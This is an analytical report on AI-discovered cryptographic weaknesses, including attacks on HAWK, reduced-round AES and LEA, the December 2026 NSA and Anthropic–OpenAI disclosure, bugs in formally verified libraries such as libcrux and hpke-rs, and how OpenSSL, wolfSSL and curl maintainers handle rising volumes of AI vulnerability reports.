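HAWK is a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review, over two years, in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Its security relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, but they did not know whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found this way. Mythos found one after about 60 hours. One agent had rejected the idea before another worked out how to use it.

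For HAWK-256, the small version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its intended security, which removes much of its appeal. The attack does not apply to other lattice schemes.

The other result concerns a weakened AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The best earlier attack of this type had to try 256 possible values and look up each one in an enormous table. Mythos devised a "fingerprint" that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the whole attack is still 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor. It requires the victim to encrypt about 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice under one key, which would take more than a million billion years at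 a billion messages a second.

The HAWK result and a preliminary result on LEA, a cipher for small devices, are easier to trust because Anthropic could run both attacks from start to finish. Mythos's attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer, while the best published attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages. In all these cases, a verified implementation would have been as vulnerable as an unverified one.

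### The December 2026 disclosure

On 2 December 2026, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other government bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The same day, the NSA urged operators of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be hard even for quantum computers.

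Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and are not programming errors. According to the companies, NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and the public faces no immediate danger. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

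The statement does not name an algorithm or specify the resources an attack would need, so outsiders can't tell whether the weakness reduces security modestly or comes close to breaking the algorithm. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

There is good evidence that the discovery is real, despite the secrecy. Two competitors reported weaknesses, and the US government changed its advice. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms in use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). However, the NSA had briefed his agency, so his assessment may not be independent.

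The best-argued guess about which algorithms are affected comes from the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and Curve25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA's advisory tells operators to look for algorithms including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and it accepts P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA as temporary choices. Valsorda also noticed that the NSA now accepts a combination of old and new key exchange that it previously advised against.

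The list of curves is weaker evidence than it seems. The advisory presents it as examples that the NSA's existing rules do not approve, so P-256 might be there even if nobody had found anything wrong with it. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes broader advice from Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing. Prince told people to assume that the warning covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Post-quantum standards replace both, so his advice may be a precaution. Neither man disclosed which algorithm is weak.

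The newest coverage is calmer. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic "apocalypse" is imminent. On 3 December, experts had told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The later joint statement doesn't contradict the experts, because it confirmed weaknesses in the mathematics but did not describe a practical attack.

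NIST (2026) assessed the research Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Anthropic had also just published papers on lattices, the basis of ML-KEM, but the companies say the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to them. Valsorda called the lattice result purely theoretical.

If Valsorda is right about the curves, much of the verified code in today's browsers and servers correctly computes a weakened algorithm. Its proofs remain true but no longer imply the security users wanted. Verified versions of the replacement, ML-KEM, are already available in libcrux and mlkem-native.

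A server must also choose the new algorithm when it sets up a connection. OpenSSL supports a hybrid key exchange that combines Curve25519 with ML-KEM, so that an attacker must break both. In CVE-2026-2673, which OpenSSL published in March 2026, a server in a particular configuration could select Curve25519 alone even though both sides supported the hybrid. Proving the ML-KEM code correct would not have prevented this, because the flaw was outside that code. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low, almost nine months before the NSA's warning.

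## What happened when verified libraries were searched?

Searches of verified cryptographic libraries have found many bugs, but nearly all of them were in the specifications or in unverified code next to the verified code. The closest thing to an exception is mlkem-native, whose proofs did not rule out some integer overflows. There is no sign that any of these searches used AI agents like those that found many flaws in OpenSSL and wolfSSL, so they provide little evidence of how well verified code would withstand such agents.

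### Sixteen bugs in six projects

In February and March 2026, Symbolic Software, Nadim Kobeissi's security firm, published four posts reporting sixteen bugs in software from Cryspen, the company behind libcrux. The posts describe close reading of the code and don't mention AI, so they are evidence about verified libraries but not about what AI can find in them. Some of the posts call the developer CE Labs, a spin-off that took over Cryspen's cryptographic engineering in June, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026).

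| Project | Bugs | Where they were |
|---|---|---|
| libcrux | 4 | Specification and proof files |
| libcrux | 2 | Signature code whose proofs the build skipped |
| libcrux | 2 | Code for ECDSA and Ed25519 signatures |
| libcrux-psq | 1 | Unverified wrapper around a verified cipher |
| hpke-rs | 2 | Unverified code for public-key encryption |
| rustls-libcrux | 2 | Unverified adapter for a TLS library |
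| Bertie, a TLS 1.3 implementation | 2 | Certificate handling and error handling |
| libcrux-iot | 1 | Hash length in an optional signing mode |

Twelve of the sixteen affected running code. The other four were only in the files that describe the code or prove things about it.

The count leaves out a bug in platform-specific code that Filippo Valsorda had reported in November 2025. On ARM processors without SHA-3 instructions, libcrux used replacement code that passed the wrong arguments. The same seed could therefore produce different keys on two machines, as Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* describes.

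### A counter that started again

The most dangerous bug in hpke-rs could cause it to reuse a nonce, a value that must never repeat under the same key. The library derived each nonce from a 32-bit message counter, which in a normal release build went from its maximum back to zero without an error. The code checked for overflow, but against a limit larger than any 32-bit number, so the check never triggered.

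After 2^32 messages in one session, the library would start reusing nonces. An attacker could then learn about the contents of messages and, with some ciphers, forge new ones. A program that sent 1,000 messages a second would reach 2^32 in about 50 days. A proof of the cipher doesn't rule out this flaw, because it assumes that each nonce is used only once.

RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), an entry in a security database for the Rust language, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (Critical), but notes that programs using the one-message functions are safe. Cryspen's own advisory, in GitHub's *Bug fixes in hpke-rs, hpke-rs-rust-crypto* (2026), lists a "potential overflow in context counter" among several other fixes. Its overall rating is High, based only on a loss of availability, whereas RustSec's is based on a loss of secrecy and integrity. RustSec's description fits the bug much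 better. Version 0.6.0 fixed it.

The other hpke-rs bug was a missing check for a key exchange that produces all zeros. RustSec's *Missing Check for All-Zero X25519 Shared Secret* (2026) says this affected programs that used hpke-rs with cryptography from another project, RustCrypto. Programs that used it with libcrux were not affected.

### Three failures in TLS

Symbolic Software's *CE Labs' Approach to TLS* describes the most important remaining bugs in running code. Two are in rustls-libcrux, which lets the TLS library rustls use libcrux for its cryptography.

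An ECDSA signature on the curve P-256 contains two 32-byte numbers. Its ASN.1 encoding puts a zero byte in front of any number whose first bit is 1, because a program would otherwise read the number as negative. The adapter insisted on exactly 32 bytes, so it rejected every signature in which either number had the extra byte. Each number has it about half the time:

1 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 75%

Symbolic Software says connections would fail with about 75% of servers. "About 75% of handshakes" would be more accurate, because a server makes a new signature for each handshake and the next attempt might succeed.

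The second bug was in TLS 1.2 encryption. The cipher returned an authentication tag, and the adapter discarded it. Symbolic Software describes this as the loss of all integrity protection, but also explains that the recipient expects a tag and will refuse the message. With a normal recipient, the bug therefore causes a failed connection rather than an undetected forgery.

Neither bug lets an attacker in. They mainly suggest that hardly anyone had used the adapter, because a developer who connected it to a few ordinary servers would have noticed a problem.

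Bertie's missing certificate validation is much worse. The client confirmed that the server held the private key for its certificate, but didn't check who had issued the certificate, whether it had expired or whether it named the right website. An attacker could make a certificate for any site, sign the handshake with the matching key and impersonate that site.

Bhargavan's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* had presented this line of work as "Verified PQ-TLS 1.3 in Rust". A correct proof of the handshake can still leave this hole if it assumes that the client already has the server's correct public key. Someone choosing a TLS library would be unlikely to guess this limitation from the word "verified".

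### The code was right and the specification was wrong

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) is the most interesting of the posts, because it concerns the proofs themselves.

ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 into d bits and later expands them again. To expand x, the standard multiplies it by 3329/2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computer division rounds down, so a program has to add half the divisor first:

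(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d

libcrux's specification added 1,664 instead, which is half of 3,329, rounded down, and the correct number for compression. With d = 1 and x = 0, it gave 832 instead of 0. The running code used the right formula.

This specification error did no harm to users. Any real attempt to prove that the correct code matched the incorrect specification would have failed and exposed the error, yet it lasted about 18 months. According to Symbolic Software, the relevant module was on a list of files whose proofs the checker accepted without checking, while libcrux's status page listed the module as verified. A second specification error, a missing step in ML-KEM encryption, went undetected in the same way.

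The third error was a statement, used in a proof, that certain 12-bit values always fit in one bit. The build skipped this proof by default because it was slow, and Symbolic Software found no automated test that switched it on.

Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) describes the fourth, which is in the proofs for ML-DSA, a US standard for signatures designed to resist quantum computers. A definition that should have multiplied x by y multiplied x by itself. The proof checker did not check the contents of this definition and relied on separate, unproved statements about how multiplication behaves. Symbolic Software calls the resulting proofs unsound, which is right in principle because contradictory assumptions can prove anything. However, the post gives no example of faulty code that the proofs had accepted.

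The same post reports two errors in executable ML-DSA code. Each number in part of a signature must be below a limit, but the function that checks signatures doubled a constant used to calculate that limit. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, this made the limit 262,066 instead of 130,994. The encoding can't hold a number above 131,072, so the check could never fail. The other error was a missing final check on a list of positions in the signature.

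libcrux would therefore have accepted some signatures that other libraries reject. Symbolic Software argues that the second error could help a forger, but doesn't demonstrate a forgery. Both errors were in modules whose proofs the build skipped, and Cryspen fixed both on 4 March.

### Cryspen's reply

Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* on 12 February, before most of the later findings. He acknowledged two bugs in unverified code, including the SHA-3 bug, which he had introduced himself, and described libcrux as a young, pre-release library. He wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far.

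That statement is true if "verified code" means running code with a complete, checked proof. None of the sixteen bugs clearly contradicts it. But Bhargavan also wrote that all the code must be reverified before Cryspen merges any proposed change, which is hard to reconcile with the skipped proofs. A user who relied on libcrux's status page would have overestimated how much of the library was verified.

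The two companies also disagree about how they treated each other. Symbolic Software says Cryspen closed its four proposed fixes, blocked it on GitHub and then applied the fixes without credit. It also says Cryspen called its disclosures irresponsible. Cryspen's advisories do credit Kobeissi with first reporting four of the problems, two in hpke-rs and two listed in GitHub's *Bug-Fixes in libcrux-ecdh, libcrux-ed25519, libcrux-psq* (2026). Both companies have a commercial interest. Cryspen sells verification work, while Symbolic Software sells audits and in May released a rival to hpke-rs.

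The code excerpts are a better guide than either company's characterizations. Anyone can check that 1,664/2 is 832, and the advisories confirm several of the other bugs.

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) covers thirteen bugs, some of which others had found first. He places nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. He also compares libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptography and finds the same types of gap in both, but thinks Amazon manages them better by documenting them and running its proofs automatically.

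In a later paper, *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) tested hax, which translates Cryspen's Rust code into a form suitable for proofs. He wrote five programs with security gaps, and all five compiled, passed functional tests and went through the translation without a warning. Because he constructed these examples, they show what could go wrong with such proofs but don't show that it has happened in libcrux.

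### Nine years of HACL* and other records

HACL* has been in use for much longer. Bhargavan, who helped build it, reports that its 245,000 lines of verified source produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and that the library also contains 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C, such as code for handling byte order on unusual processors, even though that C is only about 1% of the total. This is a good record for the verified part, but it is self-reported.

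mlkem-native's record is more mixed. An abstract for a conference talk, ICMC's *Understanding Formal Verification* (2026), says the project's verification method "failed to catch certain integer overflows". It doesn't say how serious they were or why the method missed them. This matters because the C proofs are supposed to cover integer overflow, so the problem may have been inside their intended scope. bshastry (2026), in *Cross-checking the post-quantum KEM behind the web*, also mentions two older bugs, a four-byte read out of bounds and a failure to erase secrets from memory. The developers fixed both before version 1.1.0.

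mlkem-native is unusually open about where its proofs could fail. Kostic and Chapman (2026), in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, count 191 proofs for its C code and 36 for its assembly. The two sets use different tools, and people keep them consistent by hand. For one assembly routine, the proof assumes that every input is between −8,191 and 8,191, and a separate contract for the C code has to state the same range. Nothing checks by machine that they agree. According to mlkem-native's own account, a different assembler may also produce machine code that doesn't match the bytes in the proof. An AI agent searching this library should probably start with these joins.

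### A proof can find bugs too

Writing a proof is also a way to search code for bugs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a bug found during work on SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. The bug was in the SHA-3 function that returns hash output in blocks of eight bytes. If a program had stopped partway through a block and then asked for more, the function wrote the next whole blocks over the bytes it had just delivered.

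A program that requested all its output at once got the correct bytes, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA request it in pieces, so they could get wrong ones. SymCrypt's team independently found the same bug by comparing implementations, so good testing was enough to find it.

AI can now do much of the proof writing. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that a system called CryptoProver verified code from two production libraries without changing the code. One full verification took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in model fees. People still had to supply a set of trusted mathematical facts and the requirements for the main functions.

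This is also a null result, and a much stronger one than an unsuccessful bug hunt. But the proof covered only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions for particular processors, which can have subtle errors of their own. On 29 November 2026, for example, RustSec listed an arithmetic bug in the code that the Rust library curve25519-dalek uses on processors with AVX-512 instructions.

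### Searches that found nothing

Two projects tested verified and unverified versions of ML-KEM side by side. Symbolic Software's *Crucible* (2026) ran 129 tests, based on bugs from earlier audits, on 15 implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In 1,296 test runs, it found two departures from the standard and no vulnerabilities. Both departures were in unverified code, while libcrux and mlkem-native passed every test run on them. This result is more believable because Symbolic Software is the harshest critic of Cryspen, which develops libcrux.

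The verified libraries' results still aren't much evidence for the proofs, because most of the unverified implementations passed too. Many tests also couldn't run. Of the 78 tests for ML-KEM, 54 ran on libcrux and 21 on mlkem-native. The others needed access to internal functions, including the fast polynomial arithmetic, where a rare error would be hardest to spot.

bshastry, in *Roughly one in twelve*, compared five ML-KEM libraries by fuzzing: libcrux, mlkem-native, BoringSSL, Go's standard library and Cloudflare's CIRCL, which has no connection to the vulnerability database of the same name. About 181 million comparisons revealed no disagreement on the functions that all five share. That sounds like an enormous effort, but it came from seven test programs that ran for three minutes each. The author warns that the number doesn't measure how much of the code the tests explored.

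The project did find a missing private-key check in each of two unverified libraries, Cloudflare's and BoringSSL, but neither omission was a vulnerability. It found the one in BoringSSL by reading the code, and BoringSSL's developers added the check the next day even though only test code could reach it.

The author tried all 19,767 possible inputs to Go's and Cloudflare's versions of two small rounding functions and found no errors. For functions this small, testing every input can be as conclusive as a proof. One of the two functions is the expansion function that was wrong in libcrux's specification.

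Cloudflare's library also shows that one component can pass its tests while others have bugs. The library passed all of Crucible's ML-KEM tests that it could run. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* then reported that the firm's AI agents had found seven real bugs in the library, including a critical loss of precision in a form of RSA that splits a key between several parties. Cloudflare has fixed all seven.

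### How much a clean result is worth

The value of a clean result depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose a component has a 50% chance of containing a flaw before the search. If the search would catch the flaw nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers that chance to 9%. If it would catch the flaw only one time in ten, the chance is still 47%. For most of these searches, nobody has measured the detection rate, so it is unclear how much a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw.

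Verified components are also small, so a search might find no flaws in one even if the proofs made no difference. AI found only four flaws in OpenSSL's primitives and arithmetic. If flaws were just as common in a component with a tenth as much of this kind of code, the same search would find 0.4 on average. If flaws occur independently, it would find none about 67% of the time.

Earlier testing can also explain a clean result. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a large verification effort found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, and attributes this to Rust's existing tests and analysis tools. Popular cryptographic primitives have had years of similar testing and analysis, whether or not they have proofs.

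Someone may also have found a flaw that is not yet public, since Anthropic keeps unpatched flaws secret and OpenSSL can take months to publish a report. From public advisories alone, a reader can't tell whether a search of a library found no flaws, found flaws that are waiting for a fix, or never took place.

The case for verified code therefore rests mainly on what the proofs establish, and only slightly on the lack of reported flaws. The bugs that people found support this view because they cluster outside what the proofs cover. That pattern would be weaker evidence if the searchers had concentrated on unverified code because they expected to find more bugs there.

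### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could pair verified components with unverified ones that do the same job, matching them for size, age and programming language. They would remove comments and names that reveal which one is verified. The same AI agents would then search both, with the same budget and number of attempts.

The first round should use copies with planted errors, such as a lost carry, a missing range check or a branch that depends on a secret, to measure how often the agents catch each type. The agents should see only the code, because a planted error would normally make the proof fail, and the failure would reveal the error. In the second round, the agents would search the original versions. Experts who don't know which components are verified would check the reports and record whether each flaw was in a proved function, a wrapper, platform-specific code or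 the specification.

The experiment would need more than one or two pairs. If the unverified components averaged half a detectable flaw each and proofs made no difference, six verified components should have about three flaws in total. The chance of finding none would then be only about 5%. With two verified components, it would be 37%.

If the agents caught most of the planted arithmetic errors in both groups but found real ones only in the unverified group, the proofs would explain much of the lack of findings in the verified group. If the agents found no real errors in either group, careful engineering and testing would explain it just as well.

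## Can maintainers and users keep up with the findings?

The maintainers of OpenSSL, wolfSSL and Botan have fixed almost all the publicly known flaws that AI found. But OpenSSL now receives up to 70 security reports and enquiries a month, compared with about nine a month in 2025, and many of its fixes take months to come out. Little is known about how many servers and devices then install them.

### From report to release

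A report to OpenSSL goes to a security response team, which includes staff from the project's two organisations and other developers who chose to join. Someone on the team has to understand the report, reproduce the problem and decide whether an attacker could reach it. A developer then writes a fix, others review it, and the project adapts it to each maintained version. The fix for the PKCS#7 flaw that Claude found went into seven versions, two of them only for paying customers.

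A finished OpenSSL fix may then have to wait for others, because the project generally keeps flaws it rates Moderate private until it can fix several in one release. Its advisories show five security releases of version 3.5 between 27 January and 29 September 2026, so a fix that just misses one can wait about two months for the next.

| Flaw | Severity | Reported | Fix published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
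| OpenSSL, CVE-2024-9143 | Low | 16 September 2024 | 16 October 2024, in source code only | 30 |
| OpenSSL, CVE-2025-11187 | Moderate | 11 September 2025 | 27 January 2026 | 138 |
| OpenSSL, CVE-2026-28386 | Low | 6 January 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 91 |
| OpenSSL, CVE-2026-45447 | High | 27 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 43 |
| OpenSSL, CVE-2026-54874 | Low | 18 May 2026 | 25 August 2026 | 99 |
| OpenSSL, CVE-2026-54875 | Low | 2 May 2026 | 29 September 2026 | 150 |
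| wolfSSL, CVE-2026-5194 | Critical | 26 March 2026 | 8 April 2026 | 13 |

OpenSSL users who relied on releases waited about as long for the fix to CVE-2024-9143 as for the fix to CVE-2026-54875, despite the fivefold difference between the first and sixth rows. The 30 days for CVE-2024-9143 ended when the fix appeared in the public source code. Patch releases for the affected versions followed in February 2025, nearly five months after Google's report.

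OpenSSL has since made such early public fixes less common. Under a policy change that Mráz recorded on 17 June 2026, it treats Low flaws like Moderate ones by default, so it usually keeps their fixes private until a release. This avoids showing attackers an unreleased fix, but it also keeps the flaws secret for longer. Several of the delays in the table are already far longer than the "days and weeks" OpenSSL recommends for embargoes. CVE-2026-45447 took 43 days, although the project aims to fix High flaws within a month where it can.

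Publishing early has drawbacks too. In March 2026 OpenSSL issued an advisory for a low-severity flaw, CVE-2026-2673, 25 days before the release that fixed it. One person on OpenSSL's mailing list objected that projects such as Node.js and Python build from numbered releases and would have to apply the fix by hand. They added that security scanners would flag the flaw before there was a fixed version to install, which could waste "thousands of engineering hours". They were replying to a message that called the advisory mostly informational.

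wolfSSL gives a mean time of 36 hours from report to fix. The figure is the company's own, and a fix is not yet a release. Even so, wolfSSL patched the two Berkeley flaws within hours, and it issued version 5.9.1 because of Anthropic's findings instead of waiting for a scheduled date. Its 13 days for a Critical flaw are much shorter than any OpenSSL release time in the table, although OpenSSL had no Critical flaw in this period to compare.

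### Seventy reports a month

In *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* (Caswell, 2026), OpenSSL's executive director reports that the project received a little over 400 vulnerability reports in 12 months, 43 of which led to a published CVE. The other nine in ten took about as much expert attention, and sometimes more, because it is often harder to rule out an exploit than to confirm one.

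The one-in-ten rate probably understates how many reports were right. OpenSSL published exactly 43 flaws between 30 September 2025 and mid-August 2026, which suggests that Caswell's count ended then. OpenSSL published another 22 by the end of September, including several reported in May. Many correct reports are also duplicates. CVE-2026-28389, for example, had eight finders. Other reports describe real bugs that don't affect security.

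Sorting the reports is still a lot of work. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimates that each report to his project takes hours to days (Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). If OpenSSL's reports took half a day each, sorting 70 a month would occupy one or two engineers full-time, not counting the time to write fixes. At two days each, it would occupy almost seven.

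Four people, Viktor Dukhovni, Neil Horman, Alexandr Nedvedicky and Igor Ustinov, wrote or co-wrote 33 of the 65 fixes on OpenSSL's 2026 list for version 3.5, while more than 60 people and teams found that year's flaws. Caswell is arguing for more funding, so he has a reason to stress the burden, but these credits support his claim that searching now takes few resources while the number of people who can respond has not kept up.

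Stenberg's slides include an extreme example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. Scanning 1.8 million lines of code with AI cost $315 and produced 3,560 unscreened findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times as much as the scan.

OpenSSL has responded with new rules. Since June it has asked for a separate email for each issue. OpenSSL (2026) also adopted a policy on AI-written contributions, after an increase in code changes that seemed to be at least partly written by models. Contributors who use AI for a substantial part of their code must declare it, confirm that they have reviewed and understood the output, and sign an updated licence agreement. According to the announcement, AI models discovered many of the library's recent vulnerabilities.

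OpenSSL changed its release schedule in May, apparently for reasons unrelated to the vulnerability findings. *Future release schedule* (2026) commits the project to a new major version every two years, which gives users more time to plan upgrades and does not affect security patches.

wolfSSL's account is more cheerful. The company said Anthropic's search had left its users with a stronger library. Stenberg nevertheless lists wolfSSL and GnuTLS among the projects with a heavy load of reports. In late September wolfSSL and OpenSSL each patched about a dozen flaws, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL*.

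### What happened after curl stopped paying

curl is not a cryptographic library, but Stenberg has documented its reports in unusual detail. Its bug bounty paid out $86,000 for 78 confirmed vulnerabilities over six years, about $1,100 each, according to Open Source Security's *curl vs AI with Daniel Stenberg* (2025). Then people began to submit false reports written by language models. One included debugging output for functions that did not exist, with invented memory addresses. Such reports were long and looked professional, so disproving them could take hours.

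curl ended the bounty on 1 February 2026. The reports kept coming without the money, and by autumn few of them were junk. Stenberg called the new situation "High-Quality Chaos". The reports were usually correct about the code but often wrong about security, because the models were still weak at judging whether a bug mattered. Many were duplicates from people who had run the same tools.

Ending the bounty may have discouraged some junk reports, but the models were improving at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. The volume of reports remained a problem. Stenberg (2026), *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* describes about ten new reports a day and a week spent mostly on sorting and fixing them, with 13 confirmed curl vulnerabilities waiting for publication.

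The project then decided to handle all Low- and Medium-severity reports in public from 26 October. It also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time, because many AI-assisted changes were poor and came with long machine-written explanations. OpenSSL, by contrast, had started keeping more of its Low-severity flaws private four months earlier.

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go language, offers an argument for curl's approach in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). He argues that maintainers used to owe reporters a quick reply because reporters gave them rare knowledge and kept it secret. Now maintainers and attackers can both get the same findings from a model, so secrecy achieves less. The scarce skill is now working out which findings are real, and a stranger's report helps little with that.

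This argument is strongest for shallow flaws that many people find. It is weaker for flaws like CVE-2026-5194, wolfSSL's forged-certificate flaw, where publishing the report before the fix could have exposed users to a serious attack. curl's new policy makes a similar distinction by keeping High and Critical reports private. Stenberg also rejects the suggestion that maintainers should ignore AI reports, and the 13 confirmed flaws support his view.

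### Who writes the fixes?

A finder who supplies a good patch saves the maintainers some work. OpenSSL's 2026 list for version 3.5 has 65 fixes, 17 of them credited to someone who also found the flaw. One of these finders is Dukhovni, who works on OpenSSL.

AISLE has a higher rate. Its staff are credited with fixing nine of the 20 flaws it has found on that page since September 2025, three of them jointly with OpenSSL developers. The share has fallen, from all three of its first flaws to five of the twelve from January 2026 and one of the five since then. The credits don't show how much of each patch AISLE's system wrote.

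Maintainers can have good reasons to write their own fixes. Bob Beck of OpenSSL, for example, fixed all three of the January flaws in which the code read an ASN.1 value as the wrong type. One person who fixes related mistakes together can treat them consistently.

An experiment by the security company 1Password gives another reason for caution. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested whether ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities. The experiment varied the instructions, the accuracy of the information and whether the model could revise its patch after feedback. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved.

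Both models had a low success rate. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but did not fix the cause. The researchers deliberately chose difficult flaws, and newer models have replaced both. A missing NULL check in OpenSSL's CMS code would be much easier to repair. Still, the result is a warning about automatic patching services that rely mainly on tests.

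People also write incomplete fixes. wolfSSL's first fix for CVE-2026-5501 did not cover programs with their own error-handling function. wolfSSL says it writes its code by hand, and there is no evidence that AI wrote this fix. Calif, which reported the remaining problem, proposed a patch and tested it with and without such a function. Ordinary TLS connections were not affected.

Anthropic dates the second patch to 7 May, 29 days after the first. It lists 5 April as the date of the report to wolfSSL, but that date probably belongs to the original flaw, because the first patch, version 5.9.1, did not come out until 8 April. A user who promptly installed the first patch but missed the second could have remained vulnerable.

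### The unfixed findings

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined the ledger in September and November 2026. The September figures come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and from Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

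| Status | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| All candidate flaws | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

It is better to compare the 217 fixes with the 4,866 other flaws that maintainers had already received. Comparing them with the 37,966 candidates is misleading, because people have not checked most of those. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

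Even the figure of 217 is probably too low. VulnCheck counted 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, and developers usually publish a CVE together with a fix. The ledger also went without an update from May until about the start of September, so it may lag behind actual repairs. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products with Anthropic's model. Even so, the backlog is likely growing, since reported but unfixed flaws rose by 2,770 in two months while the ledger gained 15 fixes.

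There appears to be no public breakdown for cryptographic libraries. The maintainers' advisories and Anthropic's records show at least 18 fixed flaws that Anthropic's staff or models found: nine in OpenSSL, eight in wolfSSL and one in Botan. If the ledger marks all of these as fixed, they make up about 8% of its 217 fixed flaws. This suggests that maintainers of cryptographic libraries respond better than those of most projects, but it may be wrong because the libraries' unfixed flaws are secret.

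In October, Anthropic began offering OSS Scanner, a free, opt-in service that sends maintainers its bug reports before its own staff have reviewed them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Maintainers should learn of real flaws sooner, but they must also check the reports themselves, which is the work they have the least time for.

curl's early results show the cost. According to VulnCheck, the project decided that 19 of its 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026) reports that curl confirmed six as Low. Anthropic's claimed true-positive rate is 94.2%. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a true positive.

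### From a release to a protected device

Most people get OpenSSL through an operating system or another product, so a new release protects them only after a vendor adopts it. For this reason, OpenSSL gives operating-system distributors advance notice. Many distributors keep an older version for stability and copy individual fixes into it, a practice called backporting.

Someone can easily miss a fix in this process, so a patch in the public source code doesn't guarantee that the version people run is safe. In Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Nisimi describes searching for security fixes that developers had added to a project's main code but not to a released version. Such gaps used to be very hard to find but are now easy to find.

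Copied code causes a similar problem. Some Node.js and Python packages include their own copy of OpenSSL, which doesn't change when the operating system's copy is updated. Fixing embedded devices such as routers takes more steps. The manufacturer may have received the library from a chip supplier, perhaps with modifications. It has to obtain or adapt the fix, then test and publish new firmware, which the owner has to install. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting the device, the fix may never arrive.

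Old versions add to the delay. Public support for OpenSSL 3.0 ended on 7 September 2026, according to OpenSSL's *Release Strategy*. Over the next ten weeks, OpenSSL disclosed eight flaws that affect 3.0, including one rated High. Distributors can still backport the fixes, and OpenSSL sells extended support for some older versions, but a company that built 3.0 into its own product may have nobody to backport them.

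Users of OpenSSL 3.6 could wrongly conclude that they are safe. Support for 3.6 ended on 1 November, and OpenSSL did not list 3.6 as affected by any of the eight flaws published later that month, probably because the project had stopped listing that version. All eight flaws affect both 3.5 and 4.0, the versions immediately before and after 3.6, so 3.6 almost certainly contains most or all of them.

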